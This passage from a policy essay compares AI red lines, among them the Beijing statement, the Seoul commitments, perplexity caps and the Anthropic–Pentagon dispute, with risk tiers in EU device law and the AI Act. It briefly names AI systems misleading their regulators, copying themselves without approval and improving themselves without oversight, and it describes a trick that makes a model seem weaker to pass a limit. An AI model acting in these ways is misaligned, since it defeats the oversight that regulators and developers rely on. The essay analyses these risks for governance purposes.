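- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines

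The signatories drew openly on arms control, citing Cold War cooperation between scientists and governments as a precedent and mentioning the two weapons conventions. Their plan for checking compliance differs from that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit sites. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. An international audit would examine each country's regulations rather than the models, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a later statement from the same dialogues, specifies that developers must make their case to their own country's authorities.

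### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Two months after the Beijing meeting, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The number of signatories had grown to twenty by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining the threshold at which a severe risk, unless adequately reduced, would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK government's announcement, a company that could not keep a risk below its threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies would set the thresholds themselves, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate".

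Suppose a company has promised not to proceed with a model that poses an intolerable risk, then finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company decides how much of this risk is intolerable and judges whether its safeguards bring the risk below that level. If it concludes that they do, it can release the model without breaking its promise. The promise is as firm as any red line, but the company sets the threshold and can presumably change it.

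At the same summit, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, described red lines as risks that may be "intolerable to the international community". His wording is close to the companies', but in his version the international community decides which risks are intolerable. The similarity does not show that the companies' promise came from the Beijing statement, so the promise's narrower content should not be counted as a loss. The 27 governments at Seoul agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have taken part of the decision away from the companies.

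### The end-of-2026 deadline

Sixteen months later, campaigners were still asking for shared thresholds. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, they urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay by supporters on the OECD's AI policy website, says the call launched on 22 September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations.

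The Call doesn't choose any red lines, which probably made it easier to sign. It warns that "meaningful human control" will become harder to exert, but applies the phrase to humanity's relationship with AI in general rather than to individual attacks.

As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the Call asked for. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) had narrowed the subject to seven areas, among them loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous control of critical infrastructure. But the participants did not fully agree on the specific lines, and some of the areas are very broad. Governments could draw dozens of lines within "Human rights & justice", for example.

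In the United States, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. controls on models during training and deployment
2. an internal team that tests those controls
3. an independent outside auditor
4. a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

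The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message to companies as "police yourselves".

The accord has more detailed verification arrangements than the Global Call, but it gives auditors few limits to check. Its closest equivalent to a red line is a provision that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An auditor could therefore report that a company's controls work perfectly even if no one has decided what a model must never do.

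### Limits on use and limits on behaviour

Red lines can limit either how people use a model or how the model itself behaves. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and eight other members of an expert council, illustrates the difference with surveillance. The EU's restrictions on how people may use AI to analyse video limit use, whereas a rule that an AI agent must never spy through a webcam, even to help with a legitimate request, limits behaviour.

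Limits on use bind the user, and authorities normally enforce them after a breach. Limits on model behaviour fall in practice on the developer, who can build them into a model and test them before release. These limits also have to hold against users who try to get round them, so a developer can't meet them just by showing that the model behaves well with ordinary customers. The EU's ban on nudification apps combines the two kinds of limit, since it binds both users and providers.

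Russell and his colleagues propose three tests for a good red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, the harm should be severe and obviously unacceptable, and the rule should apply consistently across places and times. The Global Call uses the word "verifiable", which adds the condition that somebody must be able to check compliance.

The council's members admit that several of its examples fail these tests. Whether an answer helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows, and countries disagree about what counts as discrimination.

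The OECD website essay raises a similar difficulty with the Beijing statement's red line on power-seeking. An agent that requests more computing power to finish a user's task has increased its power, perhaps properly. The essay tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that gives the system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but this could include installing a useful program, so the definition still needs work. It recommends identifying clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable actions, then using cases to shrink the grey area between them.

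### Testing a ban on self-replication

The essay describes unauthorised self-replication as easier to define because copying involves identifiable actions. But what the ban covers still depends on its wording. The Beijing statement rules out any system that is "able to" copy itself without approval. In the World Economic Forum version, AI systems "must not" autonomously create copies of themselves. A model that could copy itself but never did would break the Beijing rule but comply with the World Economic Forum's.

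The Beijing wording is easier to test before release, because an evaluator can put a model on an isolated computer and see whether it copies itself. But for a model with access to its own files, copying may be little more than a file transfer. The ban would then mostly be a security rule about which files and machines a model can reach.

| Question | Beijing statement on self-replication | What a drafter would still have to settle |
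|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | AI systems, by its wording; developers, through the duty to give proof | Whether it binds people who download a model and run it themselves |
| Whom does it protect? | Humanity | Nothing important |
| What triggers the duty? | A system's ability to copy or improve itself without approval | Whether routine copies count, such as those a cloud service starts when demand rises |
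| What must the duty holder do? | Make copying and improvement depend on explicit human approval and assistance | Who may approve, and how much one approval covers |
| What proof must it give? | Convincing evidence, such as tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs | How small the remaining risk must be |
| Who checks? | National regulators, with an international audit of each country's rules | Inspectors' access to models that a company has not released |
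| What follows a breach? | Restricted market access if a country's rules fall short | A penalty for the developer |

Proof is the hardest requirement to meet. The OECD website essay concedes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. It argues that these developers should have to redesign their systems, just as the operator of a nuclear plant must prove it safe before switching it on. This position is consistent, but a regulator who adopted it might have to refuse most current models, and few governments are likely to sign an agreement with that effect. A government could start with the containment test, which proves less but which a developer can pass.

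The ban on self-improvement is harder to apply than the ban on copying, because developers want their models to help build better ones. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. If a manager approves the model's use on day fifteen and it then makes thousands of changes to the training code, the company could treat that approval as covering all the changes or treat each change as lacking approval. The same problem arose with the drone's forty strikes.

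Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote a few days later that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then builds better AI again. The Beijing statement requires human "approval and assistance", while Kaplan's wording might only require someone to watch and be able to step in.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

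Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The limit on weapons would have been stricter than the Pentagon's own directive, which allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Anthropic did not intend this limit to be permanent. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but argued that current models were too unreliable for them.

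Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which blacklisted it from military contracts. In diplomacy, a red line threatens consequences for whoever crosses it, but in this case Anthropic faced the consequences for setting one.

In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Because the designations are separate, the California ruling did not remove the one upheld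 in Washington.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This should worry anyone who drafts limits on use, because a supplier seldom sees what an army does with its product, so the most reliable way to enforce such a limit is to train the model to refuse. An army has good reason to fear a product that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. But it could avoid that risk by buying from another supplier, and the designation went further than declining to buy.

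On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War, who heads the Pentagon, "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argues that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

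The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) assessed it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* He thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the current ruling stands, a company that wants to limit military use of its models will have to consider what it could lose by doing so.

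### Altman and Brockman's evolving limits

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of limit, "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer breached a limit. The education researcher Stephen Downes commented that the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

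It does include a possible measure. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) had argued for limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures to start the discussion.

To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each word that came next. (The units are often fragments of words.) The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A model that gives every correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every correct word an even chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower scores are better, so developers who accepted a limit would agree not to train a model whose perplexity falls below a certain figure.

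Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. A limit based on loss would therefore, he warned, push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

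OpenAI's models show that capability can rise a lot with little change in perplexity. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity might therefore have failed to restrict nearly three years of progress.

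In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models anyone can download, capability at the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a perplexity limit. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to them, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other parts of development.

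A developer could also cheat by making a model appear weaker than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones may be hard to distinguish from honest changes in training.

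Larsen and his co-authors also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while a perplexity limit holds. Once someone lifted or broke the limit, those methods could produce a sudden jump in capability. They still support the limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would provide more time and companies could improve the standard later.

### Whether a limit that moves is still a red line

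The OECD website essay defines red lines as "non-negotiable prohibitions", which excludes any limit that developers may pass once they have met certain conditions. But the conditions themselves can be non-negotiable, which the definition does not account for. For example, the authorities may raise a bridge's weight limit from 20 tonnes to 30 after engineers strengthen it, but a 25-tonne lorry that crossed before the work still broke the rule. The limit would be meaningless if each haulage company could decide for itself that the bridge was strong enough.

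Altman and Brockman's proposal does not yet settle who makes that decision. Landymore quotes Altman as saying that limits can increase "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". Confidence is a poor condition, because a company under commercial pressure can easily become confident. Growth in human capabilities is an even stranger condition, because if people count as more capable when they work with AI, every better model would raise the limit on the next one. A drafter would need to specify whose confidence counts and whether people's capabilities are measured with or without AI.

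The best argument for flexible limits is that nobody knows where the danger begins. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Any fixed numerical limit would therefore be a guess, and it might stop useful work on medical treatments or permit something dangerous. Safeguards also improve, and companies are more likely to accept a limit that better safety work can loosen.

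The main argument for fixed limits is that companies would otherwise judge whether their own safeguards are sufficient. A company that has just trained an expensive model wants to release it, and its rivals may be close behind, so each time it reaches a limit it has a strong incentive to decide that its safeguards are good enough. A fixed limit leaves less to argue about, and outsiders can more easily see when someone has crossed it. This matters most for irreversible harms.

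The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, sets fixed red lines. The bill, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with any listed "precursor" trait. The list is necessary because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would probably come too late.

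But the earlier a ban applies, the more ordinary systems it risks catching. Reason, a libertarian magazine, made this objection to the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to defend against Reason's objection, but Congress would still have to decide how much human involvement makes self-improvement acceptable.

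Fixed limits suit actions that nobody has a legitimate reason to want, such as a model secretly copying itself to a stranger's server. No improvement in safeguards would make such actions acceptable, so the limit never needs to change. A permanent cap on general capability would be hard to justify if safeguards became good enough, because the same ability can help develop a cure or a weapon.

A conditional limit on capability makes sense if the agreement specifies in advance what evidence a developer must provide and who outside the company will judge it. If the evidence falls short, the limit should stay in place, even if a rival has already crossed it. Such a limit works much like the boundary between two risk tiers.

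## Risk tiers from product classes to the EU AI Act

EU law has sorted medical devices into risk classes since 1993. Manufacturers can usually certify products in the lowest class themselves, but an outside organisation must approve products in the higher classes before they go on sale. The AI Act adopted much of this system in 2024, but for most of the uses it calls "high-risk", providers check their own software.

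### Four classes of medical device

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which replaced the 1993 rules, divides medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III according to their intended purpose and inherent risks. An annex sets out 22 rules for assigning the class, based on criteria such as whether the device enters the body, how long it stays there and whether it needs a power source. If several rules apply, the device is placed in the highest class that any of them gives.

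The manufacturer applies these rules first, and it has some influence over the result because the intended purpose is whatever it says the device is for. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The notified body can reject the manufacturer's classification, and if the two cannot agree, the national authority decides.

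| Class | Example | What the class requires |
|---|---|---|
| I | Wheelchair | The manufacturer compiles technical and clinical evidence and declares conformity itself. A notified body checks only special features, such as sterility. |
| IIa | Hearing aid | A notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical file of at least one device in each category. |
| IIb | Ventilator | The notified body takes its samples from narrower groups of devices and examines most implants individually. The manufacturer updates its safety report every year instead of every two years. |
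| III | Heart valve | The notified body examines the file of every device. The manufacturer normally needs clinical trials, and independent experts may review the evidence for new implants. |

An outside check can fail too. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a notified body certified its quality system. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The 2017 regulation therefore requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits, at least once every five years.

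Rule 11, as reproduced by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, applies specifically to software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Under the 1993 rules, manufacturers could place most of this software in class I and certify it themselves. The Johner Institute warns that the change could damage Europe's capacity to innovate.

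### From a pyramid to a list

In October 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a group of experts advising the federal government, proposed five levels for algorithmic systems, usually drawn as a pyramid:

1. negligible potential for harm: no special rules
2. some potential for harm: duties such as transparency and a published risk assessment, with inspections afterwards
3. regular or significant potential for harm: further measures, such as official approval before use
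4. serious potential for harm: further measures, such as a live connection through which a regulator can monitor the system at all times
5. unacceptable potential for harm: a complete or partial ban

The level would depend on how likely and severe the harm was. The Commission counted the people and organisations around the software as part of the system, so the same program could belong to different levels in different settings.

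The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 mentioned the German pyramid but proposed only two categories, high-risk and everything else. An application would be high-risk if it was used in a listed sector, such as healthcare or transport, and the way it was used there was likely to create significant risks. Software for booking hospital appointments would meet the first test but not normally the second. Recruitment and remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in any sector. The White Paper suggested that notified bodies could assess high-risk systems, and argued that independent assessment would increase trust.

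The 2021 bill dropped the sector test and created two routes into the high-risk tier. One is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and policing. The other covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an outside assessment of that product. Medical device law is one such law, so a device in class IIa or above that relies on AI is normally high-risk under the AI Act too. Device law requires the assessment because of the device's class, and the AI Act then puts the device in the high-risk tier because the assessment is required.

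The bill dropped the White Paper's suggested outside check for Annex III uses, except for some biometric systems. The Commission explained that the industry was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. It kept the power to require checks by notified bodies for the other uses later.

Under the bill, anything on the list was high-risk. During the negotiations, the Council and Parliament each added an exemption for systems that matter little to the final decision, and the result was Article 6(3). As Kaminski and Selbst explain, a provider can declare that its system poses no significant risk if the system does one of four things:

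- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, but nobody reviews the claim before the product goes on sale. Parliament's version would have required the provider to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object.

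Kaminski and Selbst warn that the exemption encourages companies to add people to a process, genuinely or for show, so that the software appears to play a minor part. The word "solely" in the GDPR creates the same incentive for companies that use the software, while the exemption mainly benefits companies that sell it.

The exemption became slightly harder for outsiders to examine in 2026. The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration duty, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment adopted in July, kept it, calling registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The amendment did delete the entry in which a provider had to summarise its grounds for claiming the exemption. The register will still show which of the four conditions the provider relies on. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but the Act gives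 no such right to journalists or rejected applicants.

| Version | Who assigns the tier? | On what evidence? | Who checks a high-risk system before sale or use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Ethics Commission, 2019 | Legislators, through common criteria | Likelihood and severity of harm | Possibly an authority, from level 3 |
| White Paper, 2020 | The EU, by listing sectors and setting a test for uses | Typical risks of the sector, and the effects of the particular use | Possibly notified bodies |
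| Commission, 2021 | The EU, by listing uses and products | Known or expected harm from each kind of use | The provider, for most listed uses |
| Council, 2022 | The EU, except where the output is "purely accessory" to a decision | How much the output contributes to the decision | The provider, for most listed uses |
| Parliament, 2023 | The provider could claim an exemption, and an authority could object | A reasoned notification | The provider, for most listed uses |
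| AI Act, 2024 | The EU, but the provider can claim an exemption | The provider's own documented assessment, with a public summary | The provider, for most listed uses |
| Amended Act, 2026 | As in 2024 | As in 2024, without the public summary | The provider, for most listed uses |

The 2026 amendment leaves the checking of Annex III systems with the provider. A new annex lists codes for the kinds of AI that notified bodies can apply to assess. Of the uses in Annex III, it includes only biometrics, with no code for recruitment, credit or welfare benefits. This suggests that nobody is preparing for outside checks on the other uses. The Commission can add codes, and it still has its reserved power to require outside assessment, but as of July 2026 it had not used that power.

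Kaminski and Selbst note that even providers of biometric systems can certify themselves if they follow published standards. For products, the amendment clarifies that a product does not need a notified body just because its AI is labelled high-risk. If product law lets a toy manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer can still do so when the toy contains high-risk AI, provided it also follows standards covering all the AI Act's requirements. Medical device law does not give manufacturers this choice for devices in class IIa or above.

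A company may therefore certify its own software for deciding who receives welfare benefits, while a hearing aid maker cannot do the same for its product. Most of this welfare software previously needed no safety assessment before use, so the Act is not a step backwards for claimants. Self-certification is also an old part of product law. But in device law it belongs to the lowest class, class I, so a reader who knows that system will expect a "high-risk" product to need more than self-certification.

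The Act took conformity assessment from product law, which it cites throughout. The Commission knew of the German pyramid, because its White Paper refers to it. A link between the pyramid and the four device classes is harder to show, because sorting things by how dangerous they are is an obvious idea that could have arisen separately.

### A CV-sorting tool

Suppose a logistics company has ten vacancies and 400 applicants. It buys software that scores each CV and shows the recruiter the best forty.

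Annex III lists software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so the tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies. Scoring people's suitability for a job is profiling, so the provider can't use the exemption by arguing that the tool only prepares for the recruiter's decision. A tool that only converted every CV into the same format could probably use it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, more than three months after the Act's deadline. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that under the draft a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice. In this example, the recruiter makes the final choice but never sees 360 of the applications.

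Once the duties apply, the provider must identify and reduce risks, use sufficiently representative data, test the tool, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as testing, data and incidents. The provider then carries out the conformity assessment itself, and nobody outside the company has to examine the tool. The provider verifies that its quality system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that the tool's development and the plan for monitoring it after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the tool.

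The logistics company must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, normally keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it controls the tool's input data, it must also ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

### An AI diagnostic device

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that marks possible tumours on lung scans for a radiologist. The manufacturer has to classify the software itself, according to Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency. A missed tumour could lead to death, which suggests class III. The manufacturer may argue for class IIb because a radiologist also reads every scan. In either class, it needs a notified body, which can dispute the classification.

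Under current rules, the notified body audits the quality system and examines the technical file, including clinical evidence that the software finds tumours in patients like those who will be scanned. A certificate lasts up to five years, with an audit at least once a year. When the AI Act's duties begin, the same assessment will also cover the Act's requirements on data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. Notified bodies that already assess devices may check these requirements if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028.

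In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act where most of its requirements would not apply directly, and on 26 March 2026 Parliament voted for the move, as Medical Device Network reported. But the negotiators' agreement of 7 May kept devices within the Act's full scope, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The industry association MedTech Europe said the Council's preference for parallel requirements had prevailed.

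The dispute continues in a separate revision of device law, on which Parliament hopes to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU. That revision could also change which devices count as high-risk under the AI Act without amending Article 6. If it moved some diagnostic software from class IIa to class I, the software would no longer need assessment by a notified body, and so would normally lose its high-risk status.

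The two products carry the same label, but an outside body keeps checking the lung software, while only the provider signs off on the CV tool. One reason is that the lung software's errors are easier to count. A notified body can compare the software's marks with later diagnoses to see how many tumours it missed. Nobody can easily tell how many of the 360 unseen applicants would have been good employees, because the company never hired them.

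### Whether a decision is a product

Kaminski argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that lawmakers make a choice when they describe the harms of AI as risks. Risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt a technology and tries to make it safe enough to use. It works best when regulators can measure the harm. It can also present political choices as technical ones, and it often doesn't compensate people who are hurt. Kaminski calls risk regulation of AI a legal transplant with several possible origins, which differ in how they hold people accountable.

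Kaminski and Selbst apply this argument to the AI Act, which they say treats AI systems like lifts or toys, although many work more like a bureaucracy. A lift either stops safely or doesn't, regardless of who is inside, but the CV tool helps an organisation make decisions about particular people, as an official does when granting or refusing a permit. Administrative law commonly gives the person affected reasons, a hearing and an appeal, while product rules set the standard the tool must meet to be sold.

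Suppose the tool wrongly rejects ten of the 400 applicants, two of them because they took maternity leave. A product regulator could reasonably accept an error rate of 2.5%. But EU fundamental rights law, as Kaminski and Selbst describe it, is usually concerned with whether someone violated a right, so the tool's correct decisions about the other 390 applicants do not weaken the two women's claims.

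Christiane Wendehorst (2022), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction between safety risks, such as injury, and fundamental rights risks, such as a recruitment system that favours men. She adds that the two overlap. Psychological harm, for example, is a safety risk if it amounts to a diagnosed illness such as depression, but may be a fundamental rights risk if it is only stress or anxiety. Legislators traditionally left rights risks to special laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

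Those laws still apply, which partly answers the criticism. If one of the women can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But those facts are hard to get. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, will not help her because it lets people claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for discrimination. In February 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

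Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act relies mainly on market surveillance authorities, many of which have experience with unsafe goods rather than rights. Finland planned to give its transport and communications agency a coordinating role, while some other countries chose their data protection authority. The same CV tool may therefore get different scrutiny in different countries.

Defenders of tiers can reply that no authority could examine every AI system, and that tiers direct its staff to the systems most likely to cause serious harm. Kaminski herself describes a British version of risk regulation that allocates enforcement this way. Under EU device law, the outside assessors, called notified bodies, could not process all the older devices in time, so in 2023 the EU gave their manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028. If every CV-screening tool and credit-scoring system also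 needed a certificate, the queue might delay lung scanners.

Article 27 of the Act also adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which medical device classes lack. Data protection regulators had complained that the 2021 bill ignored the people whom AI affects, and had said that the user of a system should sometimes assess its risks. Before first using the system, the deployer must identify who is likely to be affected and how the system could harm them, and set out what it will do if that happens, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

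This is a good answer for a city council that recruits with the CV tool, but it does not help applicants to the logistics company. Article 27 requires the assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but not from ordinary private employers. A hospital that uses the lung software does not have to do it either, because the duty applies only to uses in Annex III. Where the duty applies, the authority receives the results but does not have to approve them.

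Under the 2026 amendment, deployers can reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office is to produce a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool to help fill it in. This will reduce duplicated work, but it could also lead a council to copy a document that covers data security thoroughly and barely addresses discrimination.

Regulators' need to set priorities justifies checking some systems before others, but it does not explain why people applying to a private employer should have no impact assessment. A tier could direct regulators to recruitment tools while another rule gave each applicant a human review, so Kaminski's criticism is most convincing against relying on tiers alone.

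### A tier whose duties are suspended

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply six days later but will now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. The date for AI in regulated products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. Legislators delayed the duties because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were late.

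The delay covers the classification rules in Article 6 as well as the duties, so calling the CV tool "high-risk" before December 2027 is mostly a forecast. The provider can use the label to see what to prepare for, and a buyer can write the future requirements into a contract, which a court could enforce. Legislators did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the rule on conformity assessment, but there are no requirements in force to assess the tool against. If an advertisement promises "AI Act compliance" for the tool today, no authority can yet verify that claim.

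The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a similar position. Legislators did not postpone it, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. An applicant who invoked it now would probably be told that no system has that status yet.

Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, one lawful sale before that date exempts the whole type and model. If the provider sells its first copy of the CV tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that starts two days later needs one before its first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

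This exemption suits machines better than software. A crane can stay the same for twenty years, but an AI provider usually updates its models often, and a large enough update ends the exemption. The provider will be the first to judge whether an update is large enough, and it has a financial reason to decide that it isn't. It may also put off an improvement, such as retraining the tool on less biased data, because the change could make all the duties apply.

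Despite the postponement, a notified body must still assess the lung software, because device law continues to apply. The CV tool's provider has to comply with data protection and discrimination law, but until the new date no product rule requires anyone, even the provider, to assess the tool.

The table compares device law with the AI Act's rules for most Annex III uses, as they will apply from December 2027.

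| Question | Medical devices, class IIa and above | AI Act, most Annex III uses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Mainly the manufacturer | The provider, with lighter duties for the deployer | Extended |
| Whom does it protect? | Patients, users and others whom the device could injure | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system puts at risk | Extended to rights |
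| What triggers the duty? | A class based on intended purpose and inherent risk | A use on the list, unless the provider documents an exemption | Easier for the provider to avoid |
| What must the duty holder do? | Make the device safe and show with clinical evidence that it works | Manage risks, test the system, and meet requirements on data, logs, accuracy and oversight | Adapted, without an equivalent of clinical evidence |
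| What proof must it give? | A technical file and a notified body's certificate | Technical documentation and the provider's own declaration | Weaker |
| Who checks? | A notified body before sale and every year afterwards, and national authorities | The provider before sale, and market surveillance authorities afterwards | Weaker |
| What follows a breach? | Loss of the certificate, withdrawal from sale, and penalties under national law | Withdrawal from sale, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies | Common maximum fines, but no certificate to lose |

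## Risk tiers in frontier AI frameworks and laws

Frontier AI developers wrote their own risk tiers, whereas legislators set the risk classes for medical devices. Anthropic, the first developer to publish a full set, modelled its tiers on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

### Biosafety levels

American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. The lowest is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and the second covers common causes of disease such as salmonella. Level 3 is for germs that people can catch from the air, such as tuberculosis, and the building has to keep air from leaking out. Scientists study Ebola at level 4, where they wear pressurised suits or use sealed cabinets.

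Two federal health agencies, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), recommend a biosafety level for each kind of microbe in a joint manual. They describe the manual as guidance rather than regulation. The scientist in charge of an experiment assesses its risks and proposes a level. If the work involves genetic engineering, the institution's biosafety committee normally reviews the proposal. Under NIH guidelines, the committee needs at least five members, two of whom have no other connection to the institution.

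Most of these rules are binding because they are a condition of funding. A university that accepts NIH funds for genetic engineering research must follow the guidelines in all such research, including projects that private donors pay for. If it doesn't, the NIH can suspend or end its funding. A private company that takes no federal money can usually ignore the guidelines without breaking the law. But Congress requires laboratories that hold germs or toxins listed as especially dangerous to register with the government and admit inspectors, and violations can be crimes.

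Biosafety levels are therefore less strict in law than many people assume. But a researcher at a funded university cannot choose a level on her own, because a committee can overrule her.

### Anthropic's safety levels

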